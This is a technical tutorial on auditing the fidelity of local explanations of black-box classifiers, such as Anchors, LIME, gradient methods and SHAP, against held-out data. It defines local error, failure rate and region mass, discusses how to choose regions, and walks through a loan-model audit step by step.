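# Auditing local explanations of a black-box model with held-out data

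## What a local explanation claims and how the claim can be checked

A classifier is a function that puts each input into one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a lender's credit model takes an applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns either approve or reject. The model is a black box to anyone who can see its inputs and outputs but not the computation between them, whether because the owner keeps it secret or because nobody can follow it. We write $f$ for the model and $f(x)$ for its output on an applicant $x$. Some combinations of income, debts and payment history are common and others almost never occur, and a probability distribution $\mu$ describes how often each occurs.

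A local explanation describes how the model behaves around one input. Suppose an applicant earns 46,000 a year, owes 5,000 and has missed no payment in two years, and the model approves her loan. The lender tells her, "For applicants like you, we approve if income exceeds 40,000." Nobody can check that claim until "applicants like you" refers to a definite set, such as everyone who earns between 30,000 and 60,000, owes less than 10,000 and has missed no payment in two years. This set is the local region, $R_x$, which always contains the applicant herself. The local rule, $g_x$, is a simple classifier that can stand in for the model inside the region. Here it approves applicants who earn more than 40,000 and rejects the rest. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation as the pair $(R_x, g_x)$, and an explainer as any method that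 produces such a pair for each input. The definition doesn't restrict how the explainer produces the pair, so it covers popular methods such as LIME and Anchors, but not SHAP, whose scores come with no evident region or rule.

The pair makes the explanation a claim about other people. Our applicant already knows that the model approved her. According to the explanation, the model would also approve someone with the same clean record and an income of 52,000, but would reject someone with that record and an income of 35,000. Anyone who has a few hundred past applications and the model's decisions on them can audit the explanation by finding the applications inside her region and counting how often the rule and the model disagree.

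### Who checks, and with what

The provider of an explanation usually controls both the model and the explainer, and may benefit from how the explanations look. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give the example of a company that uses a model to screen job applications and wants its hiring to appear fair. Publishing the model would let anyone check the explanations, but a company that regards its model as valuable intellectual property will resist. So they study an auditor who sees only decisions and explanations.

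That auditor might be a regulator. *Managing explanations* (Bank for International Settlements, 2025) treats the limited explainability of complex AI models as a problem for both financial regulators and the firms they supervise. The auditor might also be a group of applicants who pool the decisions and explanations they each received, perhaps coordinated by a non-governmental organisation. A firm's own validation team can run the same check. For such teams at large US banks, the background guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 guidance. A validation team can often run the model itself, which gives it more access than the setting described here assumes.

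In the basic setting, the auditor receives only a set of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the model's output on each, and the explanation for each. The auditor cannot query the model on new inputs, such as an invented applicant with an income of 39,999. This restriction is severe, since unrestricted queries would let the auditor fill any region with test cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg chose it because they expect providers to disclose as little as they can.

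The setting also makes two assumptions that an auditor should not take for granted. The first is that the inputs are independent draws from $\mu$. This is close to true when a regulator picks files at random from a lender's archive, but not when the files come from applicants who organised because the lender turned them down. The second is that the auditor can tell whether any applicant falls inside a given region and what the local rule predicts for that applicant. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, call explanations "intelligible" when one can decide whether an explanation applies to an input, and they require that the answer depend only on the input, not on its label. The phrase "applicants like you" fails this test if nothing specifies which applicants count as similar.

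### Fidelity is not accuracy

An audited point is an input whose explanation the auditor is checking. A validation point is a held-out input used to check the explanations of audited points. Its label is the model's own output, such as approve or reject, even when that output is wrong. In most of machine learning, the label would be the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid. The audit therefore measures fidelity, the agreement between explanation and model. If the auditor used repayment records as labels, the same arithmetic would instead measure the accuracy of the local rule.

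A local explanation's fidelity to the model can differ greatly from its accuracy about real outcomes. Suppose the model misjudges 20 of 100 validation points inside one region, approving people who go on to default or rejecting people who would have repaid. A local rule that copies the model on all 100 points has perfect fidelity but is wrong about repayment 20 times. A rule that gets repayment right every time contradicts the model on 20 points, so it is a worse explanation of the model, though it might be useful to a lender. *Properties of Explanations*, a section of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, treats low accuracy as acceptable when the model is itself inaccurate and the aim is to explain what the model does.

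When the rule is wrong about an outcome, either it disagrees with the model or the model is wrong too. So within a region, the rule's error on true outcomes is at most its disagreement with the model plus the model's own error. A faithful explanation of an accurate model is therefore fairly accurate. If the model is inaccurate, an accurate rule cannot be faithful to it.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, similarly distinguishes "decision accuracy" from "explanation accuracy". Explanation accuracy is stricter than fidelity because it concerns how the system reached its output, not only whether a rule reproduces it.

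With the model's labels, the auditor also does not have to wait years to learn who repaid, and can use rejected applicants, who never got a loan to repay, as readily as approved ones.

### Local error and the failure rate

The local error of an explanation is the share of inputs in its local region on which the local rule and the model disagree:

$$L(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\left[\, g_x(x') \neq f(x') \;\middle|\; x' \in R_x \,\right]$$

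Here $x$ is the applicant who received the explanation and $x'$ is another applicant from the same population. The condition after the bar restricts $x'$ to applicants inside the region. If 40 validation points fall in the region and the rule's prediction differs from the model's on 6 of them, the auditor estimates the local error at 15%.

Readers who go back to the original paper will find a slightly different formula. In the printed definition the rule's output on $x'$ stands against $f(x)$, the model's decision on the original applicant, where it should stand against $f(x')$. This must be a slip. Read literally, it would count an error whenever the loan rule correctly predicts a rejection for someone on 35,000, merely because the woman on 46,000 got an approval. It would also make every Anchors explanation perfect by construction, since an Anchors rule simply repeats $f(x)$ across the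 whole region. The algorithm in the same paper's appendix compares the rule with the model on the validation point, as the formula above does. So does the standard measure that Nagarajan and Li (2021), in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, call neighbourhood fidelity:

$$\text{NF} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\left[\left(g_x(x') - f(x')\right)^2\right]$$

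where $N_x$ is a distribution of points around $x$. With outputs coded as 0 and 1, and with $N_x$ set to the population restricted to $R_x$, this is the average of $L(x)$ over all applicants.

Because $\mu$ appears in the definition, local error depends on the population as well as the explanation. Suppose the loan rule matches the model for every employee in the region and fails for every self-employed applicant. If 5% of the region's applicants are self-employed, the local error is 5%. If the lender then opens in a town where the figure is 30%, the local error rises to 30%, though neither the model nor the explanation has changed. Dasgupta and colleagues saw a similar effect when they divided Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, into two populations with different mixes of high and low earners. They scored four explainers on consistency, the probability that two people with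 the same explanation also get the same prediction. Anchors scored highest in one population, at 0.934, and SHAP in the other, at 0.885. They advise checking an explainer on the population where it will be used before deploying it.

An audit covers many explanations and has to condense their local errors into a figure someone can act on. The auditor first fixes an error threshold, $\gamma$, the largest local error that still counts as acceptable. The failure rate is the share of explanations whose local error exceeds it:

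$$F_\gamma = \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\left[\, L(x) > \gamma \,\right]$$

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call this quantity the explainability loss. (Their formula has $\geq$ where their wording and their algorithm have $>$, which matters only for explanations that sit exactly on the threshold.)

Neighbourhood fidelity instead averages the local errors, but an auditor can learn little from the average alone about how many people received a bad explanation, because very different explainers can share the same average. Suppose one explainer's explanations each err on 10% of their region, while another's err on 50% of the region for a fifth of applicants and on none of it for the rest. Both average 10%, but at a threshold of 20% the first has a failure rate of 0% and the second has a failure rate of 20%. This difference matters to the applicants because, with two possible outputs, a rule that disagrees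 with the model half the time is no better than a coin toss, and the second explainer gives such a rule to one applicant in five. In general, an average local error of 10% is compatible with any failure rate from zero to just under one half at that threshold.

A weakness of the failure rate is that it depends on $\gamma$. At a threshold of 5%, the ranking flips, because every explanation from the even explainer fails and only a fifth of those from the patchy one do. At 50%, no explanation from either explainer fails. This is a good reason for the auditor to fix $\gamma$ before looking at any data, as in Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's framework. The failure rate also doesn't measure how badly an explanation fails. At a threshold of 20%, an explanation that errs on 21% of its region counts the same as one that errs on 90%.

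### Region mass and locality

An explainer can bring local error to zero by cheating on the region. If $R_x$ contains only the applicant herself, a rule that repeats her decision is never wrong, and it is worthless, because it gives no information beyond the decision. At the other extreme, a region that covers all possible applicants turns the local rule into a replacement for the model, and if such a simple rule were faithful there would be little need for the model. The region mass records where an explanation lies between these extremes. It is the probability that a fresh input falls in the local region:

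$$\Lambda(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\left[\, x' \in R_x \,\right]$$

The locality of the explainer is the smallest region mass among all its regions:

$$\lambda = \inf_{x} \Lambda(x)$$

where $x$ ranges over the inputs that can occur under $\mu$. The name invites a misreading, since a *small* $\lambda$ means that some explanations are *very* local. And because $\lambda$ is a minimum, one tiny region is enough to drag it down even if the typical region is generous.

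Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat region mass as a property of an explanation, not a measure of its quality, on the grounds that nobody knows what the ideal mass would be. But the mass affects how much data the auditor has to check the explanation, since about $n\Lambda(x)$ of $n$ validation points can be expected to land in the region of $x$. If our applicant's region has a mass of 1%, a thousand validation points yield around ten with which to check her explanation. If its mass is one in a million, they will almost certainly yield none, and the auditor cannot assess her explanation.

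### Where the procedure comes from

Dasgupta and colleagues proposed estimating an explainer's faithfulness from sampled data. Besides consistency, they defined sufficiency: if an explanation given for one input also applies to a second, the second should get the same prediction, even if its own explanation is different. In their example, a model labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Any other photograph with a zebra in it should also be labelled "savannah", even if the explanation given for it is "contains a baobab tree". To estimate sufficiency, they take each sampled input, find the other sampled inputs to which its explanation applies, calculate the share of those with the same prediction, and average the shares. An explanation that applies to no other input in the sample contributes zero.

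This works only when explanations recur. In a test on movie reviews, one of their explainers highlighted every word of the review. Its consistency and sufficiency were both perfect by definition, but both were estimated at 0.0 because no two reviews shared an explanation. They also proved that other estimators have the same problem. If all explanations are distinct, two explainers can look identical on every finite sample even though one has a sufficiency of 1 and the other 0.5.

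Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg extended the idea to continuous inputs, where exact repeats are rare. Two applicants with slightly different incomes may never receive the same explanation, but one can still fall inside the other's region, which is enough for a check. They also allowed local rules that vary across the region and replaced the average with a failure rate. The audit now depends on region mass, and their main finding is that it can need impractically many samples when regions are small.

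They remark that local sufficiency "directly corresponds" to their local error. For a constant rule this is exact, because local error equals one minus local sufficiency. The correspondence fails for the loan rule, where rejecting an applicant on 35,000 would lower sufficiency even though the rule predicts that rejection. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same line of work and takes the constant case further. It establishes exactly when a learner can estimate the average label in the neighbourhood of each input. An auditor checking a constant rule needs only that average. If the rule is "approve", for example, the local error is the share of rejections in the region.

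## Choosing the region and rule each explanation is held to

The loan explanation, once made definite, has both a region and a rule. Many explanations lack one or both. LIME, for instance, gives a list of weights, and SHAP gives a list of scores. Someone then has to supply what is missing, and their choice can determine whether the explanation passes the audit.

### Anchors states both parts

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced a method that explains a prediction with an if-then rule. In one example, from a model of online loans, the rule is that if the applicant's FICO credit score is at most 649, the model predicts a bad loan. The rule's conditions define a box, which is the local region. The if-then rule gives the same prediction everywhere in the box, so the local rule is a constant.

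An anchor's precision is the share of inputs in its box that get the same prediction as the explained input, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that fall in the box. When both are measured on the population $\mu$, the local error is one minus the precision, and the region mass is the coverage. The method searches for the box with the largest coverage among those that very probably reach a target precision, which was 0.95 in the original experiments. An auditor who sets the error threshold at 5% therefore tests the anchor against that same target.

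The provider's precision figure can't replace the audit, though, because Anchors measures precision on artificial inputs. For tabular data, it holds the rule's conditions fixed and takes the other values from a random record. An income above 40,000 can therefore be combined with the debts and payment history of someone who earns half as much. On real test records, Ribeiro and colleagues found average precision between 93.4% and 99.7% across nine pairings of dataset and model. Two of the nine averages were below 95%, both on data about reoffending after prison. Average coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%.

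A higher precision target generally means a smaller box. Dasgupta and colleagues computed two anchors for one record in the Adult income data. With a target of 0.5, the anchor applied to 7,438 test records, of which 7,049 shared the explained record's prediction, so the local error was 5.2%. With a target of 0.95, the local error fell to 2.1%, but the anchor applied to only 1,690 records. Boxes can become very narrow close to the model's decision boundary, where a small change in the input flips the decision. Ribeiro and colleagues show an anchor with nine conditions, including age bracket, race, sex and occupation, for a man whom the model gave a 57% chance of earning over $50,000.

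### LIME and gradient methods leave the region open

LIME, an earlier method by the same three researchers, generates variations on the explained input, asks the model for its predicted probability on each, and fits a linear model to the answers. Variations close to the explained input count for more. Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera (2022), in *REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models*, give the default weight of a variation $z$ as

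$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{d(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two inputs and $\sigma$, the kernel width, controls how fast the weight falls. The recipient sees only the coefficients of the linear model.

This weight never reaches zero, so the region has no edge. The region isn't very local either. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) gives the default width as 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. At that width, an input one standard deviation away on every feature still gets a weight of 0.17, however many features there are.

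LIME's linear model outputs a number that approximates a probability, but the audit needs a class, so the auditor must choose a cutoff. Laugel and colleagues use 0.5. The auditor should instead use the same cutoff as the model's owner. For example, if the lender approves only applicants with a predicted repayment probability above 0.8, the cutoff should be 0.8.

LIME commonly converts each feature into a yes-or-no value, roughly "similar to the explained input on this feature" or not, and the auditor needs the same conversion to apply the rule to anyone else. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that when the model is linear and its inputs are continuous, methods that switch features on and off, including LIME, return each true coefficient multiplied by the explained input's own value. If income in thousands has a true coefficient of 0.002, the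 explanation for an applicant earning 46,000 reports 0.092, which is meaningless when multiplied by another applicant's income.

LIME's rule can contradict the decision it explains. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, found that LIME systematically fails to reproduce the model's output at the explained input. After the cut, an approved applicant might get a rule that rejects her. Checking for this uses no validation points, so the auditor may as well do it first.

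Gradient methods report how fast the model's score changes with each feature at the explained input. That gives the slope of a linear rule but not its level, and Han and colleagues proved that matching gradients pins a function down only up to a constant. The natural repair is to make the rule agree with the model at $x$:

$$g_x(x') = \text{approve if } s(x) + w \cdot (x' - x) > t$$

Here $s(x)$ is the model's score for the explained applicant, $w$ is the gradient and $t$ is the score above which the model approves. Suppose the applicant earning 46,000 has a score of 0.56, the cut-off is 0.50, and the score rises by 0.01 for each extra thousand of income. If her other features stay the same, the rule switches to rejection when her income falls by 6,000 to 40,000, the same threshold as in the earlier loan rule. An auditor who sees only decisions doesn't know $s(x)$, so the provider has to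 disclose either the score or the finished rule.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg read a gradient explanation as a claim about a small ball around the input, with a radius that depends on the method. SmoothGrad averages gradients over inputs with random Gaussian noise added. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each of $d$ features typically moves the input a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so that is a reasonable radius. A plain gradient is the limit as the noise goes to zero, so any radius is the auditor's choice. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along the straight line from a baseline of zero to the input, and almost no real applicants lie on that line.

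### SHAP has no notion of near

SHAP divides the gap between the model's output for an applicant and a baseline output among the applicant's features. One common version, KernelSHAP, does this with a weighted regression, much as LIME does. But the weight that Sevillano-García and colleagues give for it contains no distance:

$$\pi_x(z) = \frac{F-1}{\binom{F}{|z|}\,|z|\,(F-|z|)}$$

$F$ is the number of features, and $|z|$ is how many of them keep the applicant's values while background values replace the rest. With ten features, a variation that keeps only one of the applicant's values has the same weight, 0.1, as a near-copy that keeps nine. A variation that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014.

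An auditor could still draw a ball around the applicant and treat the SHAP scores as coefficients. A bad result would then be evidence against the region and rule the auditor chose, since SHAP scores were never presented as predictions of the model's decisions for the neighbours.

Other kinds of explanation also have a region, though it is easy to overlook. A counterfactual explanation names the closest input with a different outcome, such as "you would have been rejected on an income of 39,000". Dasgupta and colleagues point out that everyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual should then get her decision, so the region is a ball around her. The linear explanations of Koriche and colleagues cover every input with the same weighted sum as the explained one. If low debt and a long credit history have equal weights, an applicant with only the first falls in the same region as an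 applicant with only the second.

| Explanation | Region it supplies | Rule it supplies | What the auditor still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | A box with stated limits | The same prediction throughout | Nothing |
| Counterfactual | A ball that stops at the counterfactual | The same prediction throughout | The distance measure |
| LIME | None, though the kernel suggests a scale | A linear score | An edge, a cut-off and the feature conversion |
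| Gradient | None, or a noise level | A slope without an offset | A radius, an offset and a cut-off |
| SHAP | None | None | No natural completion |

### Ways to set a missing region

The most obvious region is everyone within a fixed radius $r$ of the applicant. Laugel and colleagues express $r$ as a percentage of the distance from the explained input to the farthest instance in the dataset, because the same raw distance can be large in one dataset and small in another. A radius is easy to picture, and it doesn't change when the auditor collects more data. But a typical applicant may have hundreds of people within the radius, while an unusual one may have none. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) fills the space with 50,000 synthetic inputs, which is possible only with query access to the model. Any distance also involves an implicit judgement about scale, such as whether one missed payment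 counts for as much as 10,000 of income.

Checking each explanation on its nearest held-out records avoids the problem of empty regions. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) did this in a test on the Adult data, using the 50 held-out records closest to the one being explained. Every explanation gets the same number of checks, but the size of the region depends on how much data the auditor has. Fifty neighbours out of 1,000 records cover 5% of the population, while fifty out of 100,000 cover 0.05%. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same explanation and both be right, because they tested whether it holds over different regions.

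Fixing the region mass avoids this. The auditor picks a mass, say 1%, and takes a reference sample of inputs separate from the validation points. Each applicant's radius is then set so that the region contains 1% of the reference sample. With 10,000 reference inputs, that is the distance to the 100th nearest. This step uses no model outputs, so the reference inputs can be unlabelled. With 5,000 validation points, each region holds around 50, and adding more makes the estimates more precise without changing the regions. The auditor also knows the locality in advance, which largely determines how much data the audit needs. The drawback is that an unusual applicant's nearest 1% may include people who are not much like them.

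A fourth option keeps LIME's kernel and gives every validation point a weight instead of a place inside or outside. The local error becomes a weighted average:

$$\hat L(x) = \frac{\sum_j \pi_x(x_j)\,\mathbf{1}[g_x(x_j) \neq f(x_j)]}{\sum_j \pi_x(x_j)}$$

Weighting held-out points by LIME's kernel holds LIME to roughly the standard it was optimised for. But it sets no clear boundary for deciding whether an explanation applies to a particular person, and a thousand points with very unequal weights may carry no more information than a hundred equally weighted ones. A compromise is to set the region's boundary where the weight falls to half its maximum, at about $0.83\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width. For a model with three features and LIME's default width, that is a radius of 1.08 standard deviations.

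Fixed mass is probably the best default when the explanation gives no region. A fixed radius is better where distance has a plain meaning, as in "within 5,000 of your income".

### How far the verdict depends on the region

Suppose the loan explanation's region covers incomes from 30,000 to 60,000 and contains 100 validation points, and the rule's prediction differs from the model's on 6 of them. The estimated local error is 6%. Such errors tend to occur near the cut-off, so suppose all 6 are among the 25 points with incomes between 35,000 and 45,000. An auditor who limited the region to that range would report 24%. An auditor who widened it to incomes between 20,000 and 100,000 might find 400 points, still with 6 errors, and report 1.5%. With an error threshold of 10%, the rule would pass in the original and wider regions but fail in the narrower one.

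Laugel and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this effect. They trained a random forest on half-moons, an artificial dataset of 1,000 points whose two classes form interlocking crescents, and ran LIME with its default settings at three points. LIME's three boundary lines had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each point. The team then compared LIME's rule with the forest on inputs spread evenly through balls of increasing radius. Agreement was clearly worse in the small balls than in the large ones, so LIME had captured the boundary's overall shape but not its local shape. On a credit dataset, LIME's average agreement within a small radius was 0.67 out of a perfect 1, and a narrower kernel raised it only to 0.70. The team's own explainer, which first finds the nearest stretch of the boundary and samples there, reached 0.85.

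More recently, Burger trained a small neural network on 2,000 half-moons points and picked 50 places where its predicted probability was between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each place he sampled inputs with Gaussian noise, then fitted a logistic rule to 3,000 of them and tested it on another 4,500. The mean squared difference between the rule's probability and the network's was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 within a distance of 0.3. The overall figure is lower because only 4.3% of the test inputs lay that close, while 78.3% lay beyond 0.7. These are squared differences in probability rather than local errors, and Burger chose places where the network is hardest to approximate with a straight line, so the gap would probably be smaller for typical inputs. More features would widen the gap. With the same Gaussian noise on ten features instead of two, fewer than two inputs in a billion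 would land within 0.3.

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested its own explainer at radii from 0.2 to 1.0 and found that fidelity fell as the neighbourhood grew, from an $R^2$ of 0.908 to 0.890. This seems to contradict the other two experiments, but *ABLE* refitted the rule at each radius, and a linear rule is easier to fit to a small region than to a large one. The other two experiments kept the same rule while shrinking the test region, so a rule made for a larger region fitted the small one poorly. An audit resembles those two experiments, because the applicant already has the explanation.

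Han and colleagues proved that for any explanation that is accurate on one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood on which its worst error is at least as large as the gap between the model and the best simple rule for all inputs together. They find an input where the explanation does badly and build a neighbourhood that contains it. That is a worst case, but their experiment on a life-expectancy model showed a milder dependence on the neighbourhood. LIME and KernelSHAP were among the best methods when they tested explanations by setting features to zero, but SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when they added continuous noise instead.

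A region can also make the audit too easy to pass. If the model approves everyone near an applicant, a linear rule that approves them all has zero error there, whatever its slope. Khadka and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that matches every nearby prediction even though its boundary points in the wrong direction. If an explanation is meant to show what would change the decision, the region must include some inputs that receive the other decision, or the audit does not test that part of the explanation.

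### Who fixes the region, and when

The provider should arguably choose the region, because the explanation is the provider's claim. If the auditor chooses it, the provider can object that the rule was never meant to apply that widely. But a provider who wants a low error can easily get one by shrinking the region until it contains almost no applicants, or by expanding it to include applicants whom any sensible rule gets right.

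A region shrunk to a single point has zero error but gives no new information. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) measures an explanation's information by how far it narrows down the functions the model could be. By this measure, common local explanations are not informative when the user assumes little or nothing about the model, but they become informative if the user may assume that the model is simple or robust. A region with non-negligible probability mass and a tested error also gives evidence about how the model treats other people, without assuming that the model is simple.

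The provider can state the region when it issues the explanation, and the auditor can set a minimum region mass. If the provider states no region, the auditor's published default applies. Burger advises specifying the intended input distribution first, then scoring the rule both across the neighbourhood and near the explained input. An auditor can apply this advice by also reporting the score on a second, smaller region, which would expose the stretched region in the loan example.

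Whoever chooses the region and rule has to do so before anyone compares the rule with the model on the validation points. Suppose a rule's true local error is 20% in each of five candidate regions, and each region has 20 validation points. The chance that a given region shows an error of 10% or less is about 21%. If the five results are independent, the chance that at least one region shows such a low error is about 68%. Candidate regions around one applicant usually overlap, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Published comparisons do not always fix the region first. Khadka and colleagues picked the radius of 0.2, where their explainer's fidelity was highest, for the rest of their experiments, and scored each competing method on that method's own neighbourhood. Their explainer's large lead over LIME, an average $R^2$ of 0.906 against 0.502, was therefore not measured on common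 regions.

A provider may look at an explanation's errors while designing its region, provided that the audit uses other data. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar et al., 2024) presents a method for finding the largest box around an input in which an explanation's fidelity stays above a chosen threshold at every point. The method samples points in a candidate box, queries the model, and enlarges the box if no sampled point falls below the threshold. Otherwise it shrinks the box. With $Q$ uniform queries, the chance of missing a low-fidelity patch that fills a share $p$ of the sampled space is at most $e^{-Qp}$. For 1,000 queries, that bound is below 1 in 20,000 if the patch fills 1% of the space, but about 90% if it fills 0.01%. A provider could use this method to attach regions to LIME explanations. The auditor would still need fresh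 validation points, because the search selects a box in which its own queries happened to meet the threshold.

### Grouping explanations instead of drawing regions

For explanations that resist all this, the auditor can fall back on the consistency and sufficiency of Dasgupta and colleagues, which group inputs by explanation. With $e(x)$ for the explanation of $x$, the two scores at $x$ are

$$m^c(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\left[f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x') = e(x)\right]$$

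$$m^s(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\left[f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x) \text{ applies to } x'\right]$$

An explainer's overall score is the average of its scores over $x$. Measuring sufficiency still requires a way to tell whether an explanation applies to a new input. SHAP doesn't provide one, so only its consistency can be measured.

The averaging estimator described earlier serves for both. For each sampled input $x_i$, let $N_i$ be the size of its group, including $x_i$ itself, and let $S_i$ be the number in the group with the same prediction as $x_i$. Then

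$$\hat M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[N_i > 1]\,\frac{S_i - 1}{N_i - 1}$$

The subtractions stop an input from vouching for itself. Dasgupta and colleagues bound the mean squared error by

$$\frac{4}{n} + B^2, \quad \text{with } B = \sum_k p_k \exp\left(-(n-1)\,q_k\right)$$

where $p_k$ is the share of inputs that receive the $k$-th possible explanation and $q_k$ is the share that count as its group. The first term is ordinary sampling noise. The second comes from explanations that turn up with an empty group, and it shrinks only when groups are large relative to the sample. To guarantee a mean squared error of at most $\epsilon$, they need $n$ to be at least the number of possible explanations times $\frac{12}{\epsilon}\log\frac{3}{\epsilon}$. That is very cautious: for 64 explanations and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it comes to about 438,000 inputs.

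Their experiments needed far fewer samples. They used decision trees as both model and explainer, with the path to a leaf as the explanation, so the true score was exactly 1. The estimate was accurate from very small samples with 64 leaves, but needed 4,300 samples to reach 0.9 with 2,048 leaves. This roughly matches the bias term. If the 2,048 leaves were equally common, around 12% of the sampled inputs would be alone in their leaf, and a perfect explainer would score 0.88.

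The bias is always downward, and it is easy to spot when the model has two classes. If a share $a$ of a group gets one prediction, the group's consistency is $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, which is never below 0.5. So an estimate well below 0.5 means that the sample was too small, however bad the explainer is. In the movie-review test, an explainer that highlighted the word with the largest weight in the model scored 0.69, Anchors scored 0.54, and an explainer that always highlighted the first word scored 0.37. The ranking is plausible, but 0.37 can't be an accurate measurement.

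The test can fail when nearly every explanation is unique, as with SHAP. SHAP's scores add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two applicants with identical scores must get the same decision. Its true consistency is therefore perfect, but the estimate on the Adult data was 0.02. Dasgupta and colleagues merged similar explanations by simplifying the scores. A coarse rounding raised the estimate to 0.95, keeping only the signs gave 0.68, and keeping only the ranking of the features gave 0.15. On a chess dataset, the same coarse rounding gave 0.0 and the signs gave 0.33. Because the best simplification varied with the dataset, an auditor who tries several may be tempted to choose the one with the best result, as when trying several regions. A good estimate also applies only to the simplified explanation, not to the one the applicant received.

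## Running the audit step by step

Once every explanation has a region and a rule, the rest of the audit is counting. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg set out the procedure in an appendix under the name `simple_audit`. Suppose a regulator picks 2,000 applications at random from a lender's archive and obtains the model's decision on each. The audit then has six steps:

1. Fix the error threshold $\gamma$ and a minimum count $k$, the smallest number of validation points that can support a verdict. The regulator chooses a threshold of 10% and $k = 30$.
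2. Split the data at random into audited points and validation points. The regulator audits 200 applications and keeps 1,800 for validation.
3. For an audited point $x$, find all the validation points that lie in its region $R_x$.
4. If there are fewer than $k$ of them, set $x$ aside as undecided.
5. Otherwise, compute the share of them on which the rule $g_x$ and the model disagree. This share is the estimated local error. The explanation fails if it is above $\gamma$ and passes if it is not.
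6. After doing this for every audited point, divide the number of fails by the number of fails plus passes. Report the result together with the number of undecided points.

In pseudocode:

```
shuffle the data
audited = first m points;  validation = the rest
fails = passes = undecided = 0

for each x in audited:
    inside = validation points that lie in R_x
    if size(inside) < k:
        undecided = undecided + 1
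    else:
        error = share of inside where g_x and f disagree
        if error > γ:  fails  = fails + 1
        else:          passes = passes + 1

if fails + passes = 0:  report "no result"
else:  report fails / (fails + passes), and undecided
```

The original pseudocode counts fails and passes but not undecided points. It has a single "else" below two nested conditions, so a programmer could take the "else" to cover points with too few neighbours and count them as passes. The algorithm's definitions rule this out because they require at least $k$ validation points in the region for both a pass and a fail.

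Three of the regulator's 200 applicants show the possible outcomes:

| Applicant | Validation points in region | Disagreements | Estimated local error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 9 | 15% | Fail |
| B | 45 | 2 | 4.4% | Pass |
| C | 12 | Not counted | None | Undecided |

Of the 200 applicants' explanations, 123 pass, 27 fail, and 50 are undecided. The failure rate among the decided explanations is 27/150, or 18%. The regulator reports this rate as an estimate from a sample, alongside the 50 undecided explanations, which may fail more or less often than the rest. Counting them as passes would have given 27/200, or 13.5%.

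### Why the data are split, and in what proportion

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's proof relies on the validation points in a region being independent draws from the people inside it. The share of those points where the rule and the model disagree is therefore an unbiased estimate of the local error. This holds only if nobody used the validation points to set the region or the rule.

The algorithm audits the first $m$ points in the file. This is harmless when the points are independent draws in no particular order, but an archive is often sorted by date or branch, so the first 200 points might all come from the same January. Shuffling the data before the audit solves this problem.

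More audited points make the failure rate more precise, while more validation points leave fewer explanations undecided. With an even split of 1,000 and 1,000, the regulator could expect about 33 validation points in A's region and 25 in B's, so B would probably be undecided, like C. The uneven split takes little extra work, since the auditor needs explanations only for the 200 audited points and just the model's decisions for the other 1,800.

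Dasgupta and colleagues avoid the split by checking each sampled input against all the others. With the loan data, this would give 2,000 audited points, each with 1,999 validation points. This method uses the data more fully, but the auditor needs explanations for all 2,000 applications. The uncertainty is also harder to calculate, because every application affects the result both as an audited point and as a check on others. The split is easier to analyse and to explain to a lender who disputes the result.

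The choice of $k = 30$ is a practical compromise, since Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's guarantee would require far more points. So few points also limit how finely the audit can measure local error. With exactly 30 points in a region, three disagreements give 10%, which passes, and four give 13.3%, which fails.

### Choosing the threshold

Burger argues that no threshold suits every case, because the acceptable error depends on the application and its consequences. The auditor therefore has to start by establishing how people will use the explanation.

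A regulator who mainly wants to catch invented explanations can use a loose threshold. Suppose the model approves 60% of the applicants in a region, and the lender supplies a rule that also approves 60% but is unrelated to the model. The two will disagree on about 48% of applicants. A threshold of 25% would catch most such rules and would rarely fail a rule whose true local error is 10%.

An applicant who plans to act on the explanation needs a stricter limit on its errors. Suppose the lender rejects someone with an income of 38,000 and tells him that applicants like him need more than 40,000. If he gets a raise and applies again, he is relying on the rule to be right at his new income. If it is wrong, he may pay another fee and have another credit check on his record. The worst errors for him are therefore cases where the rule predicts approval but the model rejects. In a region with 60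 validation points, the rule might predict approval for 40 people, 8 of whom the model rejects, and wrongly predict rejection for one other person. The local error is then 9/60, or 15%, but 20% of the predicted approvals are wrong. An auditor can set a separate limit on that share to protect such applicants.

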